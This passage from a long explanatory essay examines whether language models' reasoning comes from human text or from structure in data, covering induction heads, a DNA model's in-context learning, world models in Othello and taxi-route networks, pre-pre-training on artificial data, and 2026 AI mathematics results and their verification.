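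*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022), which the BabyLM organisers cited, found that induction heads form during a short period of training, when in-context learning also improves sharply. But afterwards, a model is worse at predicting the next token when a familiar token is followed by something different from last time. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives more direct evidence from a small transformer whose training the researchers could describe with 19 numbers. Three of these grew much larger than the rest and together formed an induction head, which accounted for the drop in error.

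This mechanism helps explain Chan and colleagues' results. Copying from earlier in a sequence helps only if items recur there, and it helps most with items too rare to memorise. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes the same matching and copying in networks trained on sequences of items and labels. But copying alone cannot solve the linear example above, because the answer, 9, does not appear in the prompt.

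### In-context learning from DNA

A better test of whether in-context learning depends on language would use a large model trained on natural data other than language, with no exercises designed to teach the ability. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*. They used Evo2, which predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence and whose largest version has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. They compared it with Qwen3, a family of language models. The largest Qwen3 model they tested has 14 billion weights and took a similar amount of computing power to train.

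The tests used 100 rules, each of which turned one string of eight 0s and 1s into another. One rule swapped every 0 and 1 and then set the first four places to 0, turning 01011100 into 10100011 and then into 00000011. For Evo2, the researchers replaced 0 and 1 with two DNA letters picked at random. With A for 0 and C for 1, this example would be ACACCCAA followed by AAAAAACC. For Qwen3, they used random digits instead. Each model received up to 128 examples of a rule and then had to apply it to a string that was not among them.

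Evo2 improved each time the number of examples doubled. Qwen3 also generally improved with more examples, but its scores sometimes dipped, especially for its smaller versions between 4 and 16 examples. With 128 examples, the two larger versions of Evo2 got more than 40 per cent of the answers right and the largest Qwen3 about 35 per cent. Guessing the most common output among the examples did worse and didn't improve with more examples, so Evo2 must have used the relation between inputs and outputs. It could hardly have learned this from human writing, since its training data were genomes.

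Evo2's results against Qwen3 don't show that DNA teaches in-context learning better than text. Evo2 was trained on long strings of the same few symbols, which are rare in text, and its architecture suits such strings. When Breslow and colleagues used actual 0s and 1s, Qwen3's scores rose sharply because its training data had included such strings. Scores on individual rules are also imprecise, since the researchers tested each rule only eight times for each number of examples. When the rule was to repeat the input unchanged, Evo2 was right five times and Qwen3 once, yet Qwen3 learns that rule easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples.

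Breslow and colleagues knew of only one earlier claim that in-context learning had arisen by itself outside language. It concerned an image model whose prompts were mostly consecutive frames, so they required little more than predicting the next frame. Chronos 2, a model that forecasts time series, can also learn from series in its prompt, but according to Breslow and colleagues, its developers trained it on artificial data made to teach that skill. Garg and colleagues describe a similar approach to tables, in which Müller and colleagues trained a transformer to approximate Bayesian inference and then used it to classify the rows of new datasets. Both systems are closer to the models Garg and colleagues trained on number sequences than to a language model.

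In-context learning did not develop reliably in the child-scale models. The DNA result makes a shortage of language itself seem a less likely reason, because Evo2 developed in-context learning without any language data. However, even the smallest version of Evo2 learned from a trillion tokens, so the result doesn't show how little data of another kind would be enough.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

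Through in-context learning, a model infers rules from its prompt. During training, a network may also build a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever produced its data. Board games are convenient for studying world models because a researcher can work out the exact position after any list of moves. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for this reason, but the best-known experiment uses Othello, a simpler game.

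In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols. The data contained no description of the rules, the board, or which squares are next to each other.

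After training, the network's preferred move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Memorising games can't explain this. The researchers trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. When tested on a set that included those games, it predicted an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time.

The researchers used probes to test whether Othello-GPT represented the board. A probe is a small separate network trained to predict a fact from another network's internal activations, in this case whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe got about 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, or roughly one per board. The same kind of probe got about 26 per cent wrong on an untrained network, so most of the information came from what Othello-GPT had learned rather than from the probe.

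A network could contain this information without using it. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then checked which moves the network predicted. For example, in the starting position, black has discs on D4 and E5, white has discs on E4 and D5, and black can play C5, D6, E3 or F4. If the disc on E4 were black, E3 and F4 would no longer trap anything, but C6 would trap the white disc on D5. After that change, a network that used its internal board should predict C5, C6 or D6, even though no legal game contains this position. Li and colleagues report that such edits could control the network's predictions, at least in some situations.

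The simplest probes of Othello-GPT, which could only add up activations with fixed weights, had failed on more than 20 per cent of squares because they looked for black and white discs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model instead represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, and that a simple probe can read the board once it looks for "mine" and "yours". This is an efficient representation, since the rules are the same for both players. The result also shows that a probe may miss a representation because researchers expected the wrong categories.

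Chess networks use the same distinction. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), simple probes of a chess network scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1, depending on which squares were counted, on a measure that penalises both missed pieces and false ones. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) found that a network trained on competitive games also represented how good the players were. A probe of this network distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 much better than a probe of an untrained network. Knowing the players' skill helps to predict their moves, because weak and strong players choose differently in the same position. Unlike records of random games, records of human games therefore contain some information about people as well as the rules. *Chess-World-Model* (2026)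 uses 10 million games to compare how well different architectures track the exact board.

### Good directions from a poor map

Legal moves are weaker evidence of a world model than they seem. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that chose columns at random, without any information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

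"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (Vafa et al., 2024) proposes testing whether a network treats different routes to the same situation alike. Its transformers were trained on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan. One that learned from the shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys. Nearly all the turns it predicted were legal, and a probe could usually read its current location. When two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. A network with a perfect map would score 1 on a test of this, but this one scored 0.10. A transformer that learned from random routes scored 0.50.

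The failures mattered when a journey went off course. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of turns with random legal ones, the share of valid journeys from the shortest-route network fell from 99 to 69 per cent. With 10 per cent replaced, it fell to 8 per cent. The random-route network still produced valid journeys 74 per cent of the time with 75 per cent of turns replaced. Even so, a map that the researchers reconstructed from its directions contained streets that could not exist.

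Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reach a different conclusion about the random-route network in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They found that it had a representation for nearly every intersection. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could detect from the network's activations, at least nine times in ten, that the taxi was there. They also changed the taxi's location inside the network by subtracting the representation of one intersection and adding that of another. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the network then chose the correct turn for the new location in more than half of the trials.

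According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network has a good map but sometimes loses track of the current intersection. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. Late in a long journey, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the network can confuse it with another. The next turn is often still legal, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. But the score for treating equivalent routes alike rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, so this confusion may not explain all of the network's inconsistency.

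There is no such dispute about the shortest-route network. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of its intersections. The network trained to give the most efficient directions therefore had a much worse map.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. A network trained on random games treated equivalent positions alike, while one trained on championship games mostly did not and failed as soon as they forced unexpected moves on it. The championship network was trained on only about 112,000 games, compared with 20 million random ones, so the amount of data may partly explain the difference. In the taxi experiment, however, a larger network given 14 times as much data from slightly varied shortest routes did no better on equivalent routes than the original shortest-route network, so variety seems to matter too. Expert players and sensible drivers avoid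 most bad positions and pointless turns, so their records leave out much of the evidence about the rules.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can also represent a situation correctly for one task and fail to apply that knowledge to another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² (a measure of fit where 1 is exact) above 0.9999. The researchers then gave it some extra training to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

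F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance should reduce the force to a quarter.

The force predictions were poor. When software searched for a formula that matched them, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same software recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

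A network can predict orbits without Newton's law by learning the shape of an ellipse and continuing the path, with no need to calculate a force. Johannes Kepler likewise described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) supports this interpretation. A transformer that could use many earlier positions learned a model based on the orbit's shape, while one limited to a few recent positions learned a model based on force. Learning the force-based model also required built-in assumptions, such as that nearby points in space are similar. The earlier failure was therefore avoidable, but accurate prediction alone did not produce the more general law.

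Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to Othello. They gave board positions random labels, trained networks on a few of them and checked whether two games that reached the same position received the same prediction. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 and an untrained one 0.71, so learning the game had not made it rely on the board in a new task. In a related test, networks trained to output the whole board often got squares wrong but still produced boards with the same legal moves as the real one.

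This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, whose probes showed that the network represented the board and whose edits showed that this representation affected its choice of move. The network learned to represent the board by predicting moves, and it kept the distinctions that mattered for that task. Its knowledge is less flexible than that of a person, who can look at the same board and count the black discs.

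### What these networks lack

General abilities require breadth, which none of these networks has. Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 symbols, one for each square where a player can place a disc, so no one could ask it about chess. Evo2's skill transfers more widely, since it extends to strings of 0s and 1s that have nothing to do with biology, but its strengths still reflect its data. It did worse than Qwen3 at shifting every symbol one place along. Breslow and colleagues suggest this is because such shifts are extremely rare in DNA, where losing a single letter can ruin a whole protein.

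The experiment used strings of 0s and 1s because the rules required no outside knowledge. Most uses of in-context learning do require it. Suppose a prompt pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, and then gives Kenya. A system that knew no geography might work out that each name has a partner, but it could not answer "Nairobi". A network can evidently learn from DNA to look for the rule, while a language model gets the countries and capitals from text. This division fits the weak version of the cultural explanation, in which text provides facts and reasoning comes from elsewhere. It doesn't show that language models acquired in-context learning separately from those facts, or that a network could transfer the skill from DNA to text.

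The experiments also give little support to the claim that any structured sequence is enough. Random Othello games contain no strategy, but every move obeys rules that people invented. Genomes are full of repeated patterns that evolution has copied and preserved. Garg and colleagues designed their sequences to teach a particular skill. Other structured data failed, including picture sequences without bursts and the shortest routes through Manhattan. What a network learns from data other than language depends on properties such as how often items recur and how much of the possible range the data cover.

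## Whether training on non-linguistic data helps a model learn language and reasoning

We can't tell from networks trained only on DNA or board games whether their skills would help with text. To find out, researchers briefly train a model on non-linguistic data before pretraining it on text, a step called pre-pre-training. Several groups have found that this makes text easier to learn, so a model can learn from other data some of what it would otherwise learn from text. But the gains are small, and one of the best-known gains disappeared when other researchers gave the comparison model better starting weights. Every model also needed training on text before it could do anything a person might ask.

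### Learning from grids of numbers

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, suggest that text is good training data because of its structure rather than its meaning. They tested this with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update at once, each based on its own state and its neighbours' states. They used small neural networks with random weights as the update rules, whereas a person chose the rule in Conway's Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton.

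Their grid is 12 by 12, and each cell starts with a random number from 0 to 9. At each step, the small network computes each cell's next number from the current numbers in that cell and the eight around it. The network's weights stay fixed during a sequence, so the same rule applies at every step. Each new sequence gets a new random network and therefore a new rule. Some rules soon produce grids that hardly change. To filter these out, the researchers compressed the record of each run and kept it only if the compressed file was more than half the original size.

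Software turns a grid into tokens by cutting it into 36 blocks of two by two cells. Each block contains four digits and becomes one of 10,000 possible tokens. For example, a block with 3 and 0 in the top row and 7 and 1 in the bottom row becomes token 3 + 0 × 10 + 7 × 100 + 1 × 1,000, or 1,703. With a marker at each end, a grid takes 38 tokens, so a sequence of 2,048 tokens fits 53 complete grids.

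A transformer then learns to predict the next token, as it would with text. A much smaller automaton shows why it has to work out a rule. Suppose there are only five cells in a row, with the ends joined. Each cell is 0 or 1, and its next state depends on itself and the cells on either side. The first two rows are:

0 0 1 0 0

0 1 0 1 0

A 0 with a 1 on just one side became 1, and a 1 between two 0s became 0. That is enough to predict most of the third row, 1 0 ? 0 1. In the row before, the middle cell is a 0 between two 1s, a pattern that hasn't come up yet, so the model has to guess. Memorising the answer won't help with the next sequence, which follows another rule. In the full experiment, a cell and its neighbours have a billion possible combinations, so a model can't see them all and has to find regularities in the rule.

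### What the grids improved

Lee and colleagues trained models with 400 million to 3 billion weights on 164 million of these tokens. They then reset the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, kept the other weights, and trained the models on web text, mathematics, or code.

They measured the result mainly by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average prediction error. A model with a perplexity of 14 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 14 equally likely tokens. On one collection of web text, a model with 1.6 billion weights reached a perplexity of 13.82 after training on grids and 14.66 without it, a 5.7 per cent improvement. The average prediction error fell by about 2 per cent, from 2.69 to 2.63.

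The paper's headline results are that perplexity fell by up to 6 per cent and training was up to 1.6 times as fast, although the best of the smallest models improved by 8.6 per cent. The 1.6 figure comes from a model with 3 billion weights trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web text. After about 61 billion tokens, including the grids, it predicted text as well as an ordinary model did after all 98 billion.

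The grids also helped more than extra text. Lee and colleagues gave other models 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text in the first stage, about ten times as much data as the grids provided. The model that started with grids still finished with 5 per cent lower perplexity and learned 1.4 times as fast. The researchers suggest that models begin by learning shallow, local patterns from text, whereas every grid sequence requires them to find and apply a hidden rule.

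The gains in reasoning were modest. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the model with 1.6 billion weights solved 37.9 per cent at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32), compared with 36.6 per cent without the grids. With one attempt, it solved 4.4 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent. On BIG-bench Lite, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the grids raised its score with four attempts from 25.9 to 36.5 per cent but slightly lowered its score with one attempt. They made no significant difference to programming in Python. These models were poor at reasoning with or without the grids, so the results are weak evidence about the abilities of current large models.

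### Better starting weights

A network starts with random weights, and its developer chooses how widely they vary. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, found that this choice could explain the benefit of the grids. They repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments with a model of 400 million weights and got a similar result, with the grids improving perplexity by 5.4 per cent. In that experiment, the numbers that initially represent each token had a spread of 1. Reducing the spread to 0.02 improved the model without grids by 9 per cent, and the grids no longer gave any advantage.

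Lee and colleagues had tried to rule out this kind of explanation by comparing their method with starting weights that imitate some simple statistics of a trained network. Training on the grids worked better, but that comparison doesn't cover the setting that Stern and colleagues changed. Stern and colleagues did not look for the best amount of grid data under the new setting, so a different amount might still have helped.

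They also found that restarting the optimiser, the software that adjusts the weights, between two stages of text made the final model worse. A comparison that does this makes the first-stage text look less useful than it is. Even without the restart, we shouldn't expect 1.6 billion more tokens of web text to teach much to a model that is about to be trained on 9 billion.

In further experiments, Stern and colleagues tuned the starting weights for every method. Training first on either grids or sequences of brackets improved a model that then learned from only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage disappeared with 1 billion tokens. This suggests that the first stage taught something useful that a model can also learn from a fairly small amount of text.

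Training on artificial data also uses computing power. When Stern and colleagues gave every method the same total amount, none of the artificial data led to better predictions of text than training only on text. This was true even when the model had only 100 million tokens of text and had to go over them repeatedly.

### Music, brackets and proteins

Lee and colleagues built on earlier experiments. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) credits Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) with first showing that training on music or code could help a network with human language. Lu and colleagues (2021) tested transfer in the other direction and found that models trained on language could adapt to vision and protein folding. Hu and colleagues (2025) used sequences of brackets such as ( [ ) ], in which every bracket eventually closes but pairs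 may cross. According to Stern and colleagues, training on these sequences lowered the perplexity of a model with 1 billion weights by about 2 per cent after 1.6 billion tokens of text. Hu and colleagues thought the brackets had prepared the model for grammatical structure.

Even simpler data can help. *Procedural Pretraining* first trained a small model on exercises such as sorting a list, merging two lists or deleting repeated items (1 2 2 becomes 1 2). After 2.1 million tokens of these exercises, the model needed only 55 per cent of the usual 655 million tokens of web text to reach the same prediction error, so each exercise token replaced about 140 tokens of text. The model needed 67 per cent of the usual data for code and 86 per cent for mathematics, though the mathematics result took 10.4 million tokens of exercises.

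More sorting exercises did not always help, and a little was often as good as a lot, so those ratios don't mean that enough exercises could replace the rest of the text. The order of the symbols mattered, at least in tests on small networks. Shuffling each training sequence, which kept the same symbols but destroyed the pattern, eliminated the benefit. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer also reduced it sharply, so those gains didn't come only from the sizes of the weights.

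In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained small models on piano music, protein sequences, cellular automata or sentences from an artificial grammar, and then on English, Dutch and Chinese text. Music, the artificial grammar and the less chaotic of two sets of automata helped most with predicting text. In the best cases, a model matched one trained only on text while using about 60 per cent as many tokens, counting both stages. Proteins helped only a little, and so did sequences of random numbers, which have no structure to learn. Some of the benefit of the first stage may therefore come from moving the weights away from a poor starting point, as Stern and colleagues' results also suggest.

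Better prediction did not lead to clearly better results on language tests. The less chaotic automata raised average scores by 0.4 points on tests without further training and 0.7 points on tests with it, but both estimates were uncertain enough that the real effect could be zero. The other non-linguistic data had effects close to zero. Starting with English Wikipedia raised the scores by 1.2 and 1.3 points and improved prediction far more than any other data did, although English was only one of the three languages.

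Veitsman and colleagues derived the rules of their artificial grammar from *Wall Street Journal* articles and replaced the words with arbitrary numbers. This gave the models a good approximation of English sentence structure without any meaning. Yet neither this grammar nor any of the other data improved results on tests of syntax by more than two points.

### Grammar or memory for earlier tokens

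The first stage may teach a model to find relevant information from earlier in a sequence, even if it doesn't teach grammar. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the bracket it closes, and to predict a block of cells, it has to find the same part of the previous grid, 38 tokens back. Predicting text often requires something similar, such as when a story returns to a character who hasn't appeared for several pages.

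Lee and colleagues found some evidence for this inside their models. When they took models trained on grids and reset the attention layers, which bring in information from earlier positions, most of the benefit disappeared. Compared with models with random weights, the models trained on grids also had 22 times as many attention heads that match the current token to its earlier occurrences, which is the matching step of an induction head.

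*Procedural Pretraining* found that keeping only the attention layers worked best for pure code, while keeping only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, worked best for web text. Keeping only the feed-forward layers reduced the amount of web text needed from 55 to 42 per cent. Lee and colleagues, however, had found that keeping those layers harmed performance on web text. The two studies used different artificial data and model sizes, and nobody has shown which difference explains the conflicting results.

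*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested grammar and retrieval directly. Models with 500 million to 3 billion weights were trained briefly on brackets, then on 21 billion tokens from one of four mixtures of text. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and mixture, the average score on ten tests of reading, science and common sense rose by at least 0.6 points. But only one combination improved steadily on BLiMP, the test of grammar. All 12 became better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a passage, seven of them steadily.

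They also compared four kinds of artificial data in models with 3 billion weights. The table shows the change relative to a model with no first stage, averaged over the four mixtures. In the last column, a negative number is an improvement.

| First-stage data | Ten general tests (points) | Grammar (points) | Error in repeating a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets whose pairs may cross | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
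| Brackets with markers for each pair | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Deleting repeated items | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

The small differences in grammar scores mean little, because those scores varied a lot during training. The harm from training on deleting repeated items, in the last row, is more striking. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest it occurred because the task only requires a model to remember which items it has seen, not where they were. But the same exercise was one of the most useful in *Procedural Pretraining*, whose models were mostly much smaller.

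A result from that paper suggests another explanation. After a tiny network was trained to delete repeated items, its accuracy on a retrieval task rose from 11 to 89 per cent when the researchers kept only its attention layers, but only to 19 per cent when they kept the whole network. This training can evidently teach retrieval, so the harm may come from what the other layers learn, and Yamaguchi and colleagues kept those layers too.

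The results from Yamaguchi and colleagues are also the best evidence that the benefits last. In models with 3 billion weights, the bracket training raised average scores by 1.2 to 1.6 points after 100 billion tokens of text. With 7 billion weights, the average gain was 0.6 points. Stern and colleagues found no advantage on their general tests for a model with 881 million weights and 50 billion tokens of text. They point out that Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the starting weights. Finding out whether the gains remain would require repeating the larger experiments with better starting weights.

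### What transfer can prove

If a model learns text faster after training on grids generated by cellular automata, it must have learned something from the grids that is useful for text. The grids contain no human knowledge, so what it learned can't have come from culture. This probably includes looking back for a relevant item, and perhaps inferring a rule from examples. The result is evidence against the view that a model can learn such operations only from language or human writing.

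The benefit of training on non-linguistic data is much less of a problem for the cultural explanation as its supporters usually state it. Finding an earlier token is a basic operation, whereas the strong version of their view concerns methods such as checking the most dangerous cause of a symptom first, which no grid contains. Learning the basic operation beforehand can help a model learn from text faster, but the model still has to get those methods from the text.

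The size of a speed-up is also a poor guide to how much of a model's ability comes from structure. The model that trained 1.6 times as fast still needed about 61 billion tokens, nearly all of them text, to catch up with the ordinary one. Without that text, it could have continued a grid but not read a question. Needing 38 per cent fewer tokens doesn't show that 38 per cent of its ability came from grids. The model may have skipped only the part of training in which ordinary models learn to look back, and learned everything else in the usual way.

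These experiments also don't show which part of text the artificial data replaced. The models went on to learn from ordinary text, so a lower prediction error could reflect better use of the language, facts or worked reasoning in that text. If the first stage improves general test scores without improving grammar, this suggests that the benefit isn't mainly grammatical, but the model could be reasoning better or just making better use of the passage in front of it.

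### Mostly artificial data, with a little language

In Lee and colleagues' largest experiment, the grids made up less than 0.2 per cent of the training data. A much stronger test would use mostly non-linguistic data and very little text. Lee and colleagues eventually want to train a model entirely on artificial data, then teach it what words mean with a small, carefully chosen collection of text. They call their current method an early prototype of this, and none of the experiments above goes that far.

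The closest evidence comes from Stern and colleagues' models trained on 50 million tokens of text. Bracket training improved their average score on 22 general tests, but only from 0.024 to 0.032 on a scale where guessing scores about 0 and a perfect model scores 1. These models had 336 million weights, and the researchers chose the amount of artificial data that gave the best predictions of text, so the result doesn't show what a large model could do after very extensive training on artificial data.

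Suppose a developer trained a large model on a trillion tokens generated by many kinds of artificial process, and then on 100 million words of English. At 1.3 tokens a word, the English would be about 0.013 per cent of the total. That is little enough text for researchers to control what it is about. They could train one copy of the model on simple stories that contain almost no science, law or mathematics, and another on the same number of words of textbook explanation. They would also need to train two models on only these texts, to measure how much a model learns from the text alone.

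The researchers would then give all four models unfamiliar problems, with every necessary fact in the prompt. If the model that had read only stories could solve problems in medicine or law about as well as an ordinary language model, that would be strong evidence that reasoning comes from structure and that a little language makes it usable. If only the model with both textbooks and artificial training succeeded, both structure and recorded methods would seem to be necessary. If all four failed, we would learn little, because the artificial data might have been the wrong kind or 100 million words might be too few to learn English well enough.

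Training on artificial data is likely to be difficult in practice. Lee and colleagues found that the benefit of the grids peaked at a moderate amount of data when each cell had ten or more possible states, but kept growing when each had two, so the choice of artificial data would matter a great deal. Models may also lose what they learned. Stern and colleagues found that models began to get worse at predicting grids, brackets and even code as soon as training on ordinary text began. Mixing a little of the earlier data into every later step prevented this but did not significantly improve how well the models predicted text.

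## Whether models can go beyond the human record

If a model's abilities came entirely from recorded culture, we might expect it to be good at passing on what people know and poor at adding to it. Language models fitted that description in 2023. By late 2026 they had proved mathematical statements that nobody had proved before, so they can add to the record in at least one field. These proofs are still compatible with the cultural explanation, because experts who traced some of them found new combinations of ideas from published papers. But current models are also trained on problems whose solutions software can check, and it is hard to tell how much of their skill comes from that training rather than from text.

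### Coffee lids and plant pots

In 2023, Yiu and colleagues asked people and models to choose between objects. In one problem, someone has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a mug sleeve and can use a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The plant pot would protect the hand from the heat, even though people associate the lid, which doesn't help, more closely with coffee. In a second task with the same objects, participants had to say which one went best with a mug sleeve, and the right answer was the lid. The researchers called the first task innovation and the second imitation.

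Forty-two children aged three to seven chose correctly 88.4 per cent of the time on imitation and 85.2 per cent on innovation. Thirty adults scored 84.9 and 95.7 per cent. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, did almost as well as people on imitation. On innovation they did much worse and tended to choose the lid again. Yiu and colleagues described the models' results only in words, so the size of the gap is unclear.

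The two tasks work well together because a model that always chose the most closely associated object would get every imitation question right but do worse than guessing on the innovation questions, getting all of them wrong. But the innovation task is a weak test of invention. People have written plenty about plant pots and hot cups, so a model could solve the problem by connecting recorded facts. The failures show that the 2023 models were bad at using the record in an unusual way, but a success would not have shown that they could go beyond it.

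A second experiment used a machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks are on it. Sometimes one block is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying blocks. The researchers then described the children's trials to several language models and asked which blocks made the machine go. The models struggled, although they had the same evidence. But they had not chosen the trials, whereas a child can pick the next block to test whatever is still puzzling.

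None of these models is current. Their successors have done much harder things, but mostly in mathematics, so those results don't show that newer models are good at finding uses for everyday objects such as a plant pot.

### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

The most carefully controlled test of 2026 uses problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of them, chose 68 he considered important and difficult from the 652 still unsolved in August. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes how five models attempted these 68 problems. A model could try each problem only once, and could spend up to $300 and work for up to 72 hours on it. It had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

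A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets, which brought its total to five at a cost of more than $220,000. Astra solved the original two problems consistently, one in all six attempts and the other in all four. Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems all failed.

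Nobody had published a solution to any of the 68, so Astra could not have memorised one. The models had no internet access, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says they could still search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Repeating the test without that collection would show how much Astra relies on searching the papers, although Astra would still have whatever it learned from such papers in training.

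The score probably understates the model's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a known result that the 18-page version could cite. By 29 October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, and many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

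### How far anyone has checked the October results

OpenAI announced that release on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It consists of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model attempted, or 9.3 per cent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent.

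Mathematicians have confirmed only part of this. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third, perhaps because it counts results differently. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes errors found within 24 hours. Besides withdrawing the three preprints, OpenAI corrected 14 other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some proofs without Lean versions will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

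A Lean proof is strong evidence, but someone still has to check that the statement it proves is the problem mathematicians wanted to solve. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for the Lean proofs in it. If the statements do match, between about 124 and 156 of the 372 results are secure, depending on whose figure is right. Even if all the other results were wrong, that would be far more new mathematics than a system limited to repeating its training text could produce.

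The success rate is harder to interpret. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, because without them nobody else can tell what kinds of problem it tends to fail on. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model generated some of the questions itself, because they seemed too specialised, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model did more than answer questions that people had left open, since finding a question worth asking is a large part of research. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.

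Few people understand the proofs yet. The model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major statement about which problems are hard for computers even to solve approximately, has a Lean version. But when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote *The Mathocalypse*, the day after the release, it appeared that humans had understood almost none of the proofs. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one. Anyone who wants to know where the model's ideas came from would therefore have to read the code as well.

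### New combinations of old ideas

When experts have traced a result to its sources, they have found a lot of earlier work. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from Astra as progress on long-standing open problems. One concerned groups, which are sets of mathematical objects that combine according to certain rules. Mathematicians had long wondered whether simpler groups could approximate every group in a particular way, and Astra's proof showed that at least one group is an exception. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

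Another of the ten results improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in a space with 1,000 or more dimensions. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, says the proof depends on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that the proof presents that argument as original. He considers this plagiarism. OpenAI says it is meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians.

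One of the October results combines existing methods in a more surprising way. It concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis is that a quantity called the real part equals 1/2 for all of these zeros. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, and someone outside OpenAI has also checked a Lean version of the proof. Leech and colleagues note that the manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, though it also proves a new result about sieves, a family of techniques for studying primes. They quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as writing that nobody had imagined anyone could prove this limit on the zeros without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

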